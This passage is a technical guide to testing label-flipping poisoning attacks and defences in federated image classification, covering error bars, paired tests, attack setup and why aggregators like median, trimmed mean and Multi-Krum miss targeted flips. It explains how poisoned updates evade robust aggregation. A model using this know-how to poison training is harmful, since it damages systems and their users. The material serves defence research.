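With five malicious clients, the overall score got worse by less than 1% on both datasets, while the target-class score got worse by 49% on FEMNIST and 44% on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that the overall score dilutes the damage to the target class.

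The evidence for the quadratic law is much weaker. On FEMNIST, doubling β from 0.33 to 0.67 roughly doubled the increase in target-class FID, from 15.5 to 33.1, but under a quadratic law it would have quadrupled. The KL estimates fit no better. With no extra weight and five malicious clients, the target class's divergence rose from 0.38 to 39.87, then fell to 22.97 with ten. The semantic damage should have appeared first, but the source class's divergence went up slightly, from 220.99 to 222.87. The measurements disagree with Shah and Ghosh's approximation for weak attacks, where it should work best, although they report close agreement between theory and experiment.

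The dilution over classes carries over to classifiers because the weighting by prevalence is the same. The quadratic law that makes small attacks disappear does not carry over, because clean accuracy falls in direct proportion to the source recall lost. Shah and Ghosh add that a defender who doesn't know which classes the attacker chose would have to watch every ordered pair, which means 90 pairs for ten classes and 3,782 for FEMNIST. Someone testing a defence chose the pair and can measure it directly.

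### Sampling error on small and large test sets

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same size would give slightly different results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for scores of this kind. For a share p measured on n examples, the standard error is

SE = √(p · (1 − p) / n)

and p ± 1.96 · SE is a 95% confidence interval. Miller writes about language models, but the formulas apply to any answers that are either right or wrong.

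On a test set of 5,000 images with 500 in the source class, an ASR of 12% has a standard error of 1.5 points and an interval from about 9% to 15%. A clean accuracy of 89% has a standard error of 0.44 points and an interval from about 88% to 90%. The accuracy estimate is roughly three times as precise because it uses ten times as many images.

However, the attack also changes accuracy by much less. Suppose it causes the model to label 50 more source images as the target class, the control model labelled all 50 correctly, and gains and losses among the other images cancel out. The standard error of each change in the table is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors for the two models.

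| Measure | Control model | Attacked model | Change | SE of the change | Change divided by SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR (500 images) | 2% | 12% | 10 points | 1.6 points | 6.3 |
| Clean accuracy (5,000 images) | 90% | 89% | 1 point | 0.61 points | 1.6 |

By convention, a change smaller than 1.96 standard errors could be due to chance. The increase in ASR is far above that threshold, but the loss of accuracy is below it. In general, measuring accuracy instead of ASR multiplies the effect by π(s) but the standard error by only about √π(s). The ratio of the effect to its standard error is therefore multiplied by roughly √π(s), which is about a third for ten equal classes and a tenth for a hundred.

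In a real case, the dog-to-cat attack with 10% malicious clients, the recall changes imply a 0.3-point drop in accuracy. That is smaller than the standard error of 0.41 points for a single model with accuracy near 78% on 10,000 images.

The standard error formula fails when the count is close to zero. If the model labels none of 500 source images as the target, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were known exactly. An exact binomial calculation shows that a true rate of up to about 0.7% is compatible with that result. This problem affects background rates, which often come from only a few images out of several hundred.

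The formula also assumes that the examples are independent. Miller found that when test questions came in related groups, such as several questions about one passage, the correct standard error could be three times as large as one that assumes independence. A test set for federated learning may have the same problem if it contains many photographs from each user.

### Comparing two models on the same images

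The table above treats the two models as if each had its own test set. In practice, a tester runs both on the same images, and some images are hard for both. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the analogy of two students who score 50% and 60% on an exam. The 10-point difference is stronger evidence that one student is better if both took the same exam than if they took it in different years, when one year's questions may have been easier.

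A paired comparison uses this by looking at each image separately. Let b be the number of images that only the control model labels correctly and c the number that only the attacked model labels correctly. Images that both get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, derive the variance, which gives

loss of accuracy = (b − c) / N

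SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N

Suppose b is 150 and c is 100 in the example above. The loss is still 50 images, or 1 point, but its standard error is now 0.32 points instead of 0.61, so the loss is 3.2 standard errors from zero. The same counts can be used in an exact version of the test that Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. If the models were equally accurate, each of the 250 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one, and at least 150 would favour the control model about once in a thousand cases.

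Kübler and colleagues used this test to compare a language model with a compressed version whose accuracy was 0.79 points lower. The difference was too small to detect when they treated the two scores as independent, but the paired test gave a p-value of about 0.00002. They estimate that ignoring the pairing in such comparisons typically overstates the standard error by a factor of 2.2.

A paired comparison therefore makes accuracy much more useful for detecting that something has changed, but it does not show which class changed. To find that out, the tester can run the same test on the source images alone, counting those that only one of the two models labels as the target class.

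Some changes in a model's predictions do not affect accuracy. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, sort a model's answers to the clean and distorted versions of an image into five groups. In two of these groups, the model is wrong both times, with either the same wrong label or a different one. The same sorting can compare a control model with an attacked model on unaltered images. If the control model labels an airplane as a ship and the attacked model gives it the target label, bird, ASR goes up, but source recall and accuracy stay the same.

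Someone proposing a defence usually wants to show that accuracy did not change. A difference that is not statistically significant is weak evidence for this, because a small test set can easily miss a real change. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares two classifiers for images of gastrointestinal disease, uses an equivalence test instead. This tests whether the difference in either direction is significantly smaller than a margin chosen in advance. The researchers chose 3 points because they judged that a smaller difference would not matter clinically.

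Like any tolerated accuracy loss, that margin allows a much larger loss in a single class, so passing an equivalence test on accuracy does not establish that every class is safe. The classifiers distinguish eight classes. If these were equally common and recall for the other seven did not change, a model could lose up to 24 points of recall for one disease and stay within 3 points of overall accuracy.

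Pairing also does not account for differences between training runs with the same settings, which produce different models because the starting parameters and the choice of clients are random. Wang compared models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines these random choices. Significant differences between the models were more common than sampling error would predict on one benchmark and less common on another. Repeating the training measures this variation, but it does not measure the sampling error if every run uses the same test images.

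A test of a defence needs to account for both the variation between runs and the error from using one particular set of 1,000 dog photographs. In the runs behind their recall breakdown, Tolpegin and colleagues found a standard deviation of up to 1.45 points in source recall. Some of this variation arose because source recall was lower when the server happened to pick a malicious client for the last round. Averaging ten runs reduces the variation between runs but not the error from the choice of photographs.

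## Setting up the attack so that the test means something

A label-flipping attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. The malicious clients may hold too few images of the source class, or the server may pick no malicious clients in the last rounds. A tester should therefore run the attack against plain FedAvg first. If the ASR stays at the background rate there, the attack is too weak to test any defence.

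### Which classes to flip

Tolpegin and colleagues compared pairs of classes that the model confuses at very different rates without an attack, and found no dependable link between confusion and vulnerability. Choosing two classes that the model already confuses therefore may not make the attack easier.

| Attack | Background rate | Loss of source recall, 30% of clients malicious | Loss of source recall, 50% of clients malicious |
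|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane to bird | 1.6% | 48.3 points | 70.5 points |
| Automobile to truck | 5.6% | 36.3 points | 54.7 points |
| Dog to cat | 20.0% | 49.5 points | 69.2 points |
| Trouser to dress | 1.8% | 40.3 points | 42.0 points |
| Coat to shirt | 5.1% | 28.7 points | 58.9 points |
| Shirt to T-shirt | 11.8% | 19.9 points | 43.4 points |

In the reported results, relabeling airplanes as birds did the most damage on CIFAR-10 in four of six settings, and relabeling dogs as cats did the most in two. On Fashion-MNIST, shirt to T-shirt has the highest background rate, but coats lost more recall than shirts in both columns.

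Part of the CIFAR-10 result comes from measuring the attack by the absolute drop in recall. The unattacked model recognized only 69.2% of dogs, so dog recall could not fall by more than 69.2 points, and it had already reached zero with 40% malicious clients. Airplane recall started at roughly 82%, so it could fall further. Relative to starting recall, the attack with 30% malicious clients reduced dog recall by about 72% and airplane recall by 59%, so the easily confused pair had the larger drop. The Fashion-MNIST result holds under the same correction. With 50% malicious clients, coat recall fell by about two thirds of its starting value and shirt recall by about 59%.

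Since the background rate does not predict the damage, a test should include at least one rarely confused pair and one often confused pair. Small effects are easier to see in a rarely confused pair. If we treat the two models' results as independent, the ASR on 1,000 test images of the source class has to rise by about 1.1 points to stand out from a background rate of 1.6%, but by about 3.5 points when the background rate is 20%. The tester should subtract each pair's background rate before comparing the pairs.

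Label flips between easily confused classes may be harder to defend against. A false label changes the model less when it is close to what the model already predicts, so the poisoned update is presumably closer to an honest one and harder to filter out.

The background rate has to be measured, because how alike two classes look to a person is a poor guide to it. Perifanis and Pavlidis describe circles and donuts as visually related, but their unattacked model labelled only 0.6% of the test circles as donuts.

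The application can also decide the pair. A spammer wants the filter to classify spam as legitimate mail, not the reverse. The tester should always fix the pairs before running the defence and publish the results for all of them, because someone free to choose afterwards could probably find a pair that makes the defence look good.

### How much of the class to poison

Most papers describe the strength of an attack by its malicious fraction, the share of clients that the attacker controls. A flip acts through relabelled examples, though, so the more informative number is the poisoned share:

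poisoned share = relabelled source-class examples / all source-class examples held by all clients

The share of clients that are malicious and the share of source-class examples that are relabelled are about equal when the data are IID and malicious clients flip every source-class example they have. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Tolpegin and colleagues, each of the 50 clients held about 100 of the 5,000 training images of dogs. Five malicious clients made up 10% of the clients and relabelled about 10% of the dog images. With non-IID data the two shares can differ widely, and an experiment from October 2026 shows how much this matters.

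### The sketch-recognition experiment

Perifanis and Pavlidis studied how attacks work when federated learning is only the last stage of training. They took a small image-recognition network already trained on photographs and trained it centrally on 40,000 sketches from Quick, Draw!, a collection of drawings from an online game. The ten classes were line, circle, square, triangle, star, T-shirt, smiley face, sun, cloud and donut. The model then recognized 97.5% of the test sketches.

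The federated stage then trained only the last layer, which has 12,810 of the network's 970,762 parameters. Each of the ten clients held between 1,015 and 1,890 sketches from seven to ten classes, in proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.35, so the data were clearly non-IID. To leave the model something to learn, Perifanis and Pavlidis gave the clients sketches that were difficult for it to classify. It classified about 90% of the clients' training sketches correctly before the federated stage began.

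Each run lasted 50 rounds. In every round, all ten clients trained for one pass over their data, and the server combined the results with FedAvg. The malicious clients relabelled every circle in their training data as a donut. Perifanis and Pavlidis drew the malicious clients separately for each fraction, so the group of five did not include everyone in the group of three. They tested the models on 5,000 sketches, 500 of them circles.

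| Malicious fraction | Share of all training data held by malicious clients | Circles relabelled (poisoned share) | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 (0%) | 0.60% | 97.62% |
| 10% | 9.8% | 31 (2.2%) | 0.60% | 97.64% |
| 30% | 34.3% | 888 (64.3%) | 12.60% | 96.48% |
| 50% | 50.1% | 296 (21.4%) | 0.60% | 97.68% |
| 100% | 100% | 1,381 (100%) | 97.80% | 87.92% |

Five clients, half of the total, held half the training data but had no measurable effect, while a group of three raised the ASR to 12.6%. The group of three held nearly two thirds of the circles, and the group of five held about a fifth. One client was in both groups and, based on the published counts, held at most 265 circles, so the other two clients in the group of three held at least 623, or 45% of all the circles. An attacker who captured only those two would have relabelled more than twice as many circles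 as the group of five did.

The five clients could still do harm with a different attack. When they planted a backdoor, it reached an ASR of 31.3%, compared with 21.9% for the group of three. The backdoor used sketches from nine classes, so it did not depend on how many circles a client held.

Multiplying the rise in ASR by the attacked class's share of the test set matched the accuracy loss when all clients were malicious, and it also works for the weaker attack. With 30% malicious clients, the ASR rose by 12 points in a class that makes up 10% of the test set, so the expected accuracy loss is 1.20 points. The measured loss was 1.14 points.

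Perifanis and Pavlidis conclude that the ASR depends on the poisoned share and not on the malicious fraction. The order of the results in the table supports this, but the table has only one run for each fraction and nothing between 21.4% and 64.3%. Three clients can be chosen from ten in 120 ways, and most of the other choices would presumably have held fewer circles. A stricter test would keep the number of malicious clients fixed and vary how many circles they relabel.

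The ASR was also surprisingly low, at 12.6%, given that 64.3% of the clients' circles had the label "donut". A model trained to convergence on the pooled data should favour "donut" for circles it cannot tell apart. One reason is that 50 rounds were too few, since the ASR was still rising, from 11.8% in round 40 to 12.6% in round 50. The test circles may also have been unusually hard to flip, because the model had already trained on 403 of the 500 with their correct labels during the central stage, and the clients trained on harder drawings than those in the test set.

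For the same reasons, a poisoned share from one experiment does not carry over to another. A share of 21.4% had no effect on the sketch model, but Tolpegin and colleagues lowered dog recall by 25.4 points with only about 20%. They trained the whole network from scratch, and their server picked only 5 of 50 clients per round. With ten malicious clients among the 50, at least two of the five picked were malicious in about a quarter of the rounds, and roughly 40% or more of the dogs in those clients' combined data were labeled "cat".

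The sketch experiment also shows why the FedAvg run has to come first. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran the FLTrust defence with the same groups of clients, and the ASR was again 0.60% with both 10% and 50% malicious clients. Those two results are not evidence that FLTrust works, because FedAvg did equally well.

### When the malicious clients take part

If the server picks only some clients in each round, the final result depends on which clients trained last. Tolpegin and colleagues separated the runs at their default setting (five malicious clients out of 50, with five picked per round) by whether the last round included a malicious client.

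| Attack | Final source recall, no malicious client in the last round | Final source recall, at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane to bird | 82.5% | 73.9% | 8.6 points |
| Automobile to truck | 89.4% | 77.3% | 12.1 points |
| Dog to cat | 73.1% | 57.5% | 15.6 points |
| Trouser to dress | 96.3% | 84.3% | 11.9 points |
| Coat to shirt | 89.6% | 51.5% | 38.1 points |
| Shirt to T-shirt | 73.2% | 49.8% | 23.4 points |

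The average difference was 12.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 24.5 points on Fashion-MNIST. At this setting, a given round has a 42% chance of including at least one malicious client, so two runs of the same coat-to-shirt attack could end 38 points apart because of a single random draw. Comparing two defences with one run each could easily show a difference that comes from luck instead of the defences.

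The swings continued throughout training. When a round had three or four more malicious clients than the one before, source recall fell by as much as 40 to 60 points, and it recovered by similar amounts when their number dropped again. When malicious clients took part only before round 75 of 200, source recall fell at first but ended at about the level of an unattacked model, though a few CIFAR-10 runs needed an extra 50 to 100 rounds to reach that level. When the attack ran from round 75 to the end, final source recall in the CIFAR-10 example was about 10 points below the unattacked model's.

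A test should keep the attack running until the last round, unless it measures recovery. It should also state how the server picks clients. Tolpegin and colleagues point out that Google's keyboard app Gboard trains only on phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so malicious devices that are always available could be picked more often than honest ones. They simulated this by giving each place in a round a 60% to 90% chance of going to a malicious client. When the attacker controlled at least 10% of all clients, source recall could fall by more than 20 points.

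### Averaging over rounds

The usual remedy for these swings is to measure the model after each of the last rounds and average the results. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* proposes this for backdoors, using the last 10% of the rounds, and the same calculation works for a label flip. Let T be the number of rounds, L the number of rounds at the end that we average, and ASR(t) the ASR after round t:

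mean ASR = (1 / L) · Σ ASR(t), for t from T − L + 1 to T

spread = √( (1 / L) · Σ (ASR(t) − mean ASR)² ), over the same rounds

For 50 rounds, L is 5. If the last five values are 10%, 12%, 40%, 11% and 12%, the mean is 17% and the standard deviation is 11.5 points. Measuring only the final model would give 12%, or 40% if training had stopped two rounds earlier.

The formulas here differ slightly from the paper's, which sum one more value than they divide by. With 50 rounds, the paper's formulas sum six values and divide by five, so an attack with a constant ASR of 50% would score 60%. The paper also calls the second quantity a variance, but it is a standard deviation because it takes the square root.

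Averaging can remove most of the luck of the last round. In the coat-to-shirt attack, the difference of 38.1 points and the 42% chance of a malicious client imply a standard deviation of about 19 points for the recall of a single final model. If each round's recall depended only on the clients in that round, averaging the last 20 of 200 rounds would reduce this to about 4 points. (The standard deviation of at most 1.45 points in their recall breakdown is too small for single final models that differ this much, so it probably describes some kind of average.)

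The average has two drawbacks. It lags behind when the ASR is still climbing, as it was in the sketch experiment with 30% malicious clients. In that case the tester should train for longer or at least publish the curve. The average also doesn't describe any actual model. If the operator releases the model from the last round, users get that model even if that round happened to be a bad one. The final value and the spread are therefore worth reporting alongside the mean.

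### Repeating the run

The spread over rounds cannot replace repeated runs, because all the rounds of one run share the same starting parameters, the same division of the data and the same malicious clients. Repeating the run with new random seeds varies these. The tester should first average over the last rounds within each run and then compare the run averages. With R runs whose averages have a standard deviation s, the standard error is

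SE = s / √R

Suppose five runs give mean ASRs of 8%, 12%, 15%, 9% and 16%. Their average is 12%, the standard deviation s is 3.5 points and the standard error is 1.6 points. With so few runs, a 95% interval needs a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96, which gives a range of about 7.6% to 16.4%. Treating the 25 individual rounds as independent results would make the interval much too narrow.

Tolpegin and colleagues averaged ten runs, while Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each setting once and say that their results therefore have no confidence intervals. Repetition matters even more with non-IID data, because a new draw of malicious clients also changes the poisoned share. Each run should be listed with its own poisoned share, since an average over runs at 5% and 60% would not show the attack's effect at either level.

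When comparing FedAvg with a defence, the tester should use the same list of seeds for both. Each pair of runs then has the same malicious clients and the same division of the data, so the tester can take the difference within each pair. Perifanis and Pavlidis kept their malicious groups the same for both aggregation rules, so at least luck in the choice of malicious clients did not affect their comparison.

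### How many clients an attacker could control

Researchers disagree about which fractions of malicious clients are worth testing. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviews 50 papers on defences. It describes 20% as a common benchmark and uses it so that its results are comparable with earlier ones. Other experiments go up to 50%.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2021) argues that attackers who control a large share of clients do not exist in large deployments. Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of its clients. They would have to buy devices at about $25 each or build a network of hijacked ones and keep it hidden from security software. An insider at an app company might reach a double-digit percentage, but could probably also control the server, which the usual threat model assumes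 is honest. The paper puts the practical limit at 0.1% of clients for an attacker who only changes data, and at 0.01% for one who breaks into the devices and rewrites their updates.

If 0.1% of clients are malicious, a server that picks 50 clients per round would select a malicious one about once in 20 rounds. In one study, data poisoning at this level lowered FedAvg's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 85.1%. The researchers take results like this as evidence that federated learning is highly robust in practice.

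That conclusion does not cover targeted flips. The attacks in their experiments aimed to lower accuracy on all classes, so overall accuracy was the right measure. If a targeted flip lowered overall accuracy by the same 1.5 points on a task with ten equally common classes, and recall on the other nine did not change, the source class would have lost 15 points of recall. The number of malicious clients can also understate the attacker's influence. Shejwalkar and colleagues allow a malicious client to train on up to 100 times as much data as an average one. At that limit, 0.1% of the clients would have about 9% of the weight in FedAvg. They found that capping how much data each client may contribute was an effective defence against data poisoning.

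*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* also rejects fractions of 20% to 50% as unrealistic but uses 1% to 10%, with clients picked at random. It objects particularly to tests that guarantee the attacker a fixed number of places in every round. If a server picks 10 of 100 clients for a round, an attacker needs to control about 70 of the 100 to be 99% certain of getting at least four places.

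Much of this disagreement comes from assuming different deployments. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) distinguish attackers who take over real devices from attackers who register fake ones. Taking over real devices is expensive, so they expect such an attacker to control less than 1% of clients. Fake clients are cheap because one computer can imitate many phones, so an attacker might control more than 10% of clients if the operator does not check that they are genuine. Large services such as Gboard have protections against this, but an application built on third-party software may not. A fake client has no data of its own, so to flip labels the attacker would first need to find images of the source class, which is easy for common objects.

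A small federation also limits which percentages of malicious clients are possible. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe federations of 2 to 100 organizations, such as banks or hospitals. In a group of ten hospitals, one malicious member is 10%, so fractions of 1% or 5% are impossible. They found data poisoning completely ineffective in this setting, even against FedAvg, and add that contracts and professional IT staff make attacks less likely. This finding again concerns attacks on overall accuracy. The sketch experiment also had ten clients, and three of them had an effect because they held most of one class. Hospitals that specialize in different diseases could also each hold most of one class.

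It makes sense to test a range of malicious-client fractions and to say which of them the deployment could plausibly face. High fractions are still useful for finding where a defence breaks down. Low ones need more careful measurement. Tolpegin and colleagues measured a 3.2-point loss in dog recall with 4% malicious clients. For a single pair of models tested on 1,000 dog images, a loss of that size is only about 1.5 standard errors and could be due to chance. A tester who finds no difference between FedAvg and a defence at 1% or 2% may have too few images or runs to detect one.

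### Whether label flipping is too weak a test

The other objection is that any reasonable defence will stop a label flip. Khan and colleagues found that about 40% of the papers they reviewed rely on simplistic attacks, and they include label flipping among these. A defence tested this way can appear robust because nobody attacked it seriously. They recommend attacks designed against the particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. Mozaffari and colleagues leave data poisoning out of their experiments because rewriting updates is strictly stronger. An attacker who can send any update can send the one that flipped labels would have produced.

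A paper that tests only label flipping should not claim protection against attackers who rewrite their updates. But an attacker who can only change labels, though weaker, is realistic. Changing labels requires no access to the training software, so Shejwalkar and colleagues expect such an attacker to reach ten times as many clients. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, give the example of a secure email system that trains its spam filter on its users' reports. A hostile user may be unable to tamper with the system but can still mark spam as legitimate. Designers of defences sometimes choose this threat model deliberately. *AntiFLipper* (2025), for example, limits the attacker to changing its own local data.

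A weak attack can also separate good defences from bad ones, though it sometimes ranks them in an unexpected order. Peng and colleagues compared the plain average with aggregation rules built to resist malicious updates, and proved that the plain average has the smaller worst-case error under label poisoning when clients' data differ enough. A client that trains normally on false labels can shift the model only by a limited amount, whereas an attacker who writes its own updates has no such limit. The robust rules guard against the second kind of attacker by discarding or shrinking unusual updates. If honest clients also differ widely, these rules discard useful information, which can do more harm than the false labels. The error in their proof measures how well the model fits the honest clients' data as a whole, so the proof does not establish that averaging protects the source class.

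Label flips can be more dangerous than the standard test suggests. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) found that an attacker who can change only labels can do serious damage by flipping a small number of well-chosen ones. The study measured overall accuracy on simple classifiers, and the attacker could see the model during training, so the size of the effect may be different for a targeted attack on a neural network. In the standard test, a client relabels every airplane as a bird, without selecting which examples to flip. This is the easiest version of the attack to stop, and a defence that stops it may not stop an attacker who selects labels carefully.

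## Defences that keep accuracy high while the targeted class is lost

Most defences compare the updates that clients send and remove or down-weight the unusual ones. They can miss a targeted flip because a poisoned update is almost the same as an honest one. The largest relative differences are in the parameters that feed the source and target outputs, and these parameters are a tiny fraction of a large network. If the defence misses these differences, the model can stop recognising the source class while its overall accuracy barely changes.

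### Where a poisoned update differs from an honest one

The last layer of a classifier receives a list of features, a, from the layers before it and computes one output for each class i:

o(i) = w(i) · a + b(i)

Here w(i) is a row of weights and b(i) is a single number, the bias. The softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(o(i)) / Σⱼ exp(o(j))

The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class c:

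L = −log p(c) = −o(c) + log Σⱼ exp(o(j))

To find the error at output i, we differentiate L with respect to o(i). The first term gives −1 if i is the labelled class and 0 otherwise, which is −y(i), where y(i) is the label's value for class i. The second term gives exp(o(i)) / Σⱼ exp(o(j)), which is p(i). The result is the error that Jebreel and colleagues use in their analysis, predicted probability minus label:

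∂L/∂o(i) = p(i) − y(i)

By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights w(i) is (p(i) − y(i)) · a, and the gradient for the bias is p(i) − y(i).

Now suppose an honest and a malicious client each hold the same airplane photograph at the start of a round. Both have the same model, so they compute the same features and the same probabilities. When we subtract the honest gradient from the malicious one, the probabilities cancel and only the labels remain:

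difference for w(i) = (y_honest(i) − y_malicious(i)) · a

This is +a for the airplane output, −a for the bird output and zero for every other class. In the last layer, the two clients therefore first differ only in the weight rows and biases for airplane and bird.

The flip also affects the earlier layers. The error signal that reaches the features is Σᵢ (p(i) − y(i)) · w(i), and for this photograph the two clients' signals differ by w(airplane) − w(bird). But the difference is harder to see in the early layers, because each client's other images also change them and both clients label those images alike. Jebreel and colleagues add that early layers mostly extract features common to many classes, and that large networks have many redundant parameters. They expect the contrast in the last layer to sharpen during training. The errors for the other classes shrink as the model learns them, but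 the source and target errors stay large because the clients keep pushing the model in opposite directions.

To measure how label-flipping changes a client's gradient, one client was trained twice from the same ResNet18 model, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters. The client used its correct CIFAR-10 labels the first time and relabelled its cats as dogs the second time. The lengths of the two gradients were then compared, and the angle between them was measured.

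| Part of the update | Length, honest | Length, poisoned | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Last layer | 72.94 | 100.23 | 69.19° |
| Source and target outputs | 23.38 | 64.43 | 115° |
| The other eight outputs | 55.30 | 65.95 | 18° |

If a server compares the two updates in full, they are nearly identical vectors. In the rows for cat and dog, the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, so they partly cancel out.

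The distance between the two updates, calculated from their lengths and angles, is about 2,500 overall but only about 77 in the output rows for the source and target classes. Most of the change is therefore in the earlier layers, where it is hard to notice because it is only 0.7% of the update's length. In the source and target rows, the distance is more than three times the length of the honest gradient. These rows have 1,026 parameters in a standard ResNet18, about 0.01% of the total.

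Jebreel and colleagues then plotted all clients' updates in two dimensions. With a small digit classifier of about 22,000 parameters and IID data, honest and poisoned updates separated clearly whether the plot showed whole updates, the last layer, or only the source and target rows. With ResNet18 and IID data, the separation disappeared for whole updates but remained for the last layer. With moderately non-IID data, the two groups separated well only in the source and target rows.

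### Median and trimmed mean

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter and takes the middle one. For the trimmed mean, it drops a fixed number of the sorted values from each end and averages the rest. Both rules stop a client from moving a parameter far with one extreme value.

They don't stop a group of clients from pushing a parameter in the same direction. The table shows invented changes to one weight of the bird output. In both rows, seven honest clients send changes that average −1, while three malicious clients send +5, +5 and +6. The trimmed mean drops the three highest and three lowest values.

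| Changes from the seven honest clients | Honest mean | FedAvg | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.3, −1.2, −1.1, −1.0, −0.9, −0.8, −0.7 | −1.0 | +0.9 | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | −1.0 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

In the first row, the honest clients nearly agree and both rules work well. In the second, the honest values vary more, and both rules raise the weight although the average honest update would lower it. The trimmed mean removes all three malicious values, but it also removes the three lowest honest ones, and this second removal alone changes the sign of the result.

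If a fraction m of the clients send values above the honest ones, the median lands at the honest clients' quantile 0.5 / (1 − m). With 30% malicious clients this is the 71st percentile of the honest values, and with 40% it is the 83rd. The harm depends on how spread out the honest values are, and the shift recurs in every round. Small errors also add up over a large model. If each of D parameters is off by ε, the model is off by a distance of ε · √D, which fits the square-root growth that Jebreel and colleagues cite for such rules.

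When the honest clients agree closely, the median can protect a class well. *Robust Federated-Learning-Based Classifier for Smart Grid Power Quality Disturbances* tests a median-based defence against a targeted attack on one type of electrical disturbance. Accuracy on that class was close to 0% without the defence, but with it, accuracy was about 93% when 10% to 40% of the clients were malicious.

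### Multi-Krum

Multi-Krum compares whole updates instead of single parameters. For each of the n clients in a round, the server adds up the squared distances from that client's update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where f is the number of malicious clients it expects. It then averages only the updates with the lowest totals. An earlier version, Krum, keeps just the update with the lowest total.

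The distance between two updates is calculated over millions of parameters, so ordinary variation between clients can hide the effect of a label flip. Suppose two honest clients in the ResNet18 experiment sent updates that were each 351,000 long and only 10° apart. The distance between the updates would be about 61,000. If the flip moved one of them another 2,500 at a right angle to the line between them, the distance would grow by less than 0.1%.

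Multi-Krum may even score malicious clients better than honest ones, because it favours updates with close neighbours. Malicious clients share an objective, and Jebreel and colleagues found that their gradients were more alike than those of honest clients. If 8 of 20 clients are malicious and Multi-Krum keeps the best 12, all eight could be among them. The malicious share would then be 67%, which is worse than the 40% under plain averaging.

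Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean also need an estimate of how many clients are malicious. If the estimate is too low, poisoned values stay in the average even when the rule ranks them as the most unusual. If it is too high, the server throws away more honest data than necessary.

### Rejecting updates that lower accuracy

Some servers could test updates on correctly labelled validation examples instead of comparing the updates with each other. The server builds the shared model with and without a client's update, and rejects the update if including it lowers accuracy by more than a set threshold. This catches a client that ruins the whole model, but a targeted flip is harder to catch because the source class affects overall accuracy only in proportion to its share of the validation examples.

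Suppose there are ten equally common classes and six malicious clients, and each client's update lowers recall on the source class by 5 points. Each update then lowers overall accuracy by only 0.5 points, or less if the target class improves. If the server's threshold is a 1-point drop in accuracy, it accepts all six. If their effects add up, the source class loses 30 points of recall in that round, and the server compares the next round's updates against the damaged model.

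The server could instead score each client's model before averaging. Muallem and colleagues suggest this for their intrusion detector, where the malicious client's own accuracy fell by 15.6 points when it randomly reversed 60% of its labels. They expect a comparison on shared test data to expose a client that reverses at least 40% of its labels. That threshold does not directly apply to a targeted flip, which in a balanced ten-class task changes only a tenth of the client's labels, all in the same direction. If the client's own model lost the source class completely, its accuracy would drop by up to 10 points. This could stand out among IID clients, but with non-IID data, honest clients' models may differ by as much because they trained on different classes.

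A server with validation data can calculate the recall of every class from the same predictions. In the example above, it would see a drop of 5 points for airplanes instead of 0.5 for the whole set. Each class has fewer images than the whole set, so these estimates would be noisier, and an honest client without airplane photographs may also lower airplane recall. Jebreel and colleagues raise the more basic objection that realistic validation data require knowledge of the clients' data, which federated learning is meant to keep from the server.

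### Clustering the last-layer gradients

Jebreel and colleagues based their own defence, later named LFighter, on the two rows where the clients disagree. It does not need to know in advance which classes the attacker chose. When clients hold a mix of classes, each round has five steps:

1. The server extracts the last-layer gradients from every client's update.
2. It adds up the length of the gradients for each output over all clients and takes the two outputs with the largest totals as the probable source and target.
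3. It splits the clients into two clusters according to their gradients for those two outputs, using k-means, a standard clustering method.
4. It gives each cluster a score and discards the one with the lower score.
5. It combines the remaining updates with FedAvg.

The score assumes that the malicious clients are fewer, more alike, or both:

score = (clients in the cluster / all clients) × average widest angle

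A client's widest angle is the angle between its gradient and the most different gradient in the same cluster. Each cluster's score is its share of the clients multiplied by its average widest angle. If one cluster has 6 of 20 clients and an average widest angle of 40°, its score is 0.3 × 40 = 12. If the other has 14 clients and an average of 70°, its score is 0.7 × 70 = 49, so the server discards the first cluster, which has the lower score. When both clusters have ten clients, only the angles affect which one is discarded, so the method can work even if half the clients are malicious.

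Even when there is no attacker, the server discards some honest clients in every round, because k-means always returns two clusters. Jebreel and colleagues use a different clustering method for clients that each hold a single class.

They tested the defence on three tasks with 0% to 50% malicious clients. In the CIFAR-10 test, 20 clients took part in each of 100 rounds, and the malicious ones relabelled dogs as cats. They averaged the results of the last ten rounds and reported five measures: test loss, overall accuracy, source recall, attack success rate and the stability of source recall during training. Stability matters because an operator may start using the model before training ends. They measured stability with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of source recall over the rounds divided by its mean.

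On CIFAR-10 with IID data, FedAvg, the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum all did worse as the malicious fraction grew. The new defence and FoolsGold, an older defence that penalizes clients with similar updates, remained effective at every fraction. With moderately non-IID data, only the new defence remained effective. The next table shows the coefficient of variation for the IID case, where lower is better. At a malicious fraction of 50%, the median was used in place of the trimmed mean because the two rules are then equivalent.

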